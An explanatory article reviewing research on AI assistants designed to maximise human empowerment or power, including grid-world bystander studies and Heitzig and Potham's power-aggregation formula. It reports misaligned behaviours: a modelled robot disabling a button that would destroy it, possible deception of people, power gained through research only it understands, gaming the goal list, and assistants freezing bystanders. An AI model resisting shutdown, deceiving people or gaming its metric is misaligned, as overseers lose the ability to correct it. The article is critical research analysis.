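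The remedy worked better in practice than this suggests. Reddy and colleagues analysed 540,000 examples of people typing, playing games and controlling simulated robots, and the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. In another study, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose directions the program had rotated by a random angle. The program tried different angles and kept those with high scores. In less than 30 minutes, it usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which people find easy to reverse in their heads. The correlation between score and performance was 0.87. The remedy may have worked this well because the researchers estimated the information with a small neural network and little training, so regular behaviour, which is easier to learn, may have scored higher.

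Their data also included an earlier Lunar Lander copilot, for which the one-step score was negatively correlated with success. To prevent crashes, the copilot ignored many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over where the spacecraft ended up. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured influence on the final state. An assistant's designers therefore need to know something about users' goals, namely whether users want to control what happens next or the final outcome.

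Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure whether people achieve their goals, because this measure falls when someone scrambles the keys, however users react. But to use it, someone has to list the possible goals and model how people would pursue them.

### The person next to the user

Even an assistant that empowers its user may reduce other people's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and support the user's goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

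| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost influence in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. Assistants that inferred goals often froze a bystander who came near the user.

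Defenders of empowerment can reply that goal inference did worse in every row, although the difference was clear only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation assumed the bystander would move at random.

The study counts any loss of a bystander's influence, however small, compared with an assistant that shuffles boxes at random and sometimes frees people by accident. If an assistant had no systematic effect on bystanders, random error alone could produce a loss in about half of the layouts. The loss rates of 27% and 31% mean that bystanders usually had at least as much influence as with the random assistant. The study is good evidence that an assistant can harm bystanders without intending to, but weaker evidence about how much harm to expect.

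One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. Someone still has to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant has to know what every bystander could do.

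### Sharing power among many people

Heitzig and Potham propose a more principled way to combine people's interests. Their robot doesn't form beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It uses a model of how people would behave if they had each of many possible goals, including the mistakes they would make, and calculates each person's individual power from how often they would succeed. It then combines these values, $I_h$ for person $h$, into a total:

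$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from requirements, as they did for individual power. The formula must count everyone equally, and the total must rise when anyone gains power. The total must also rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as their order stays the same. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged, so it mostly reflects people who have little power.

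The number $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1 bit. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total can't rise above zero, however powerful the other becomes. With $\xi = 3$, if eight people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain by the other seven can make up for the loss. A robot that used this formula therefore wouldn't trap a neighbour to give its owner more power.

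The formula assumes a fixed set of people. The total is 2 bits for one person with 2 bits but only 1 bit for two such people, so each birth would lower it. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind when the population can change.

A similar formula combines the totals over time and over uncertain futures, so the robot avoids temporary losses and gambles. The robot then chooses better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. This "soft" maximisation limits the damage if the measure is wrong.

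### How such a robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behaviour in several small models. One concerns the number of options on a menu. Each new option is another goal the person could achieve, but a longer menu also leads to more mistakes. If $\beta_h$ describes how reliably the person chooses and $\zeta$ is the exponent in individual power, the best number of options is about

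$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta_h = 3$ and Heitzig and Potham's suggested $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers 19 options, whereas an empowerment-maximising robot would keep adding options forever. With 19 options, this person would pick the right one only 53% of the time. Many people would find that overwhelming, although Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot won't overwhelm people. A larger $\zeta$ would shorten the menu.

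The robot also asks for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers their score by 1%, they score 0.891 for attaining their goal when the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 when it asks once and 0.958 when it asks twice, so it asks once. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

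The robot's response to being switched off is more worrying. In Heitzig and Potham's model, it usually lets people pause it, unless it expects them to do so too often or they depend heavily on its help. But in most cases it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot does this only when its survival increases people's power, so it's unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. However, the robot makes this judgement using its own model of the world, and people are most likely to need the button when that model is wrong.

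They list other possible problems without analysing them formally. The robot might deceive people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them cooperate. A suggested penalty for the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's own model would discourage this. The robot might also do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves.

The evidence for the 2026 proposal is so far theoretical. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a grid world but also called for tests with real people and independent attempts to make the approach fail.

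### Choosing convenient goals

Individual power depends on which goals are on the list. At the original restaurant, diners who want soup or salad get the right dish 74% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and only these two goals, a diner's individual power is $\log_2(0.74^2 + 0.74^2) = 0.13$ bits. Adding the goal "some dish arrives", which is always achieved, raises individual power to 1.07 bits, although nothing at the restaurant has changed. A robot that could influence the list would have a reason to fill it with goals like this, or to leave out goals that are hard to achieve.

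Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" goals and an inaccurate model of the world, which they describe as wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot could game the choice of goals, and are studying a design change that would prevent it.

One defence is to fix the list of goals before training and prevent the robot from changing it. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from the general knowledge about human goals in large language models, which wouldn't require data about any particular person. They also consider weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would reduce the value of irrelevant goals, but as the weights became more precise, the robot would again be guessing what people want.

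### Watching for a slow loss of influence

People's influence is worth measuring even if no AI ever maximises it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control over society through the gradual spread of AI, without any sudden takeover. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that control can erode through many unremarkable transfers. If no single step looks alarming, we can notice the loss only by measuring influence repeatedly.

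Asking people whether they are satisfied may not reveal a loss of influence. Suppose that users of a recommendation service get what they want 80% of the time, and that if we shuffled their goals among them, they would succeed 30% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' satisfaction floor is then 0.77 bits. Over several years, the service starts to offer everyone much the same things, and people's tastes adapt. They still get what they want 80% of the time, but the shuffled rate is now 70%, and the floor has fallen to 0.04 bits. This doesn't prove that people have lost influence, since the floor is only a lower bound, but it is a reason to investigate.

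The floor would be less useful as a training target. The service could raise it by making its results less useful to anyone who hadn't asked for them. If this lowered the shuffled rate from 30% to 10% and left the other rate at 80%, the floor would rise from 0.77 to 1.97 bits, although users would get what they want no more often. The service could also persuade people to ask for things that it can easily supply. A high floor may therefore be a good sign before training, but afterwards it may only mean that the service has learned one of these shortcuts.

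Soft maximisation reduces the pressure to find shortcuts but doesn't remove it. A developer who trains an assistant to increase people's power would therefore need a separate check, and would have to keep its results out of training. For example, the developer could ask a random sample of users what they want before they start, then record what they get.
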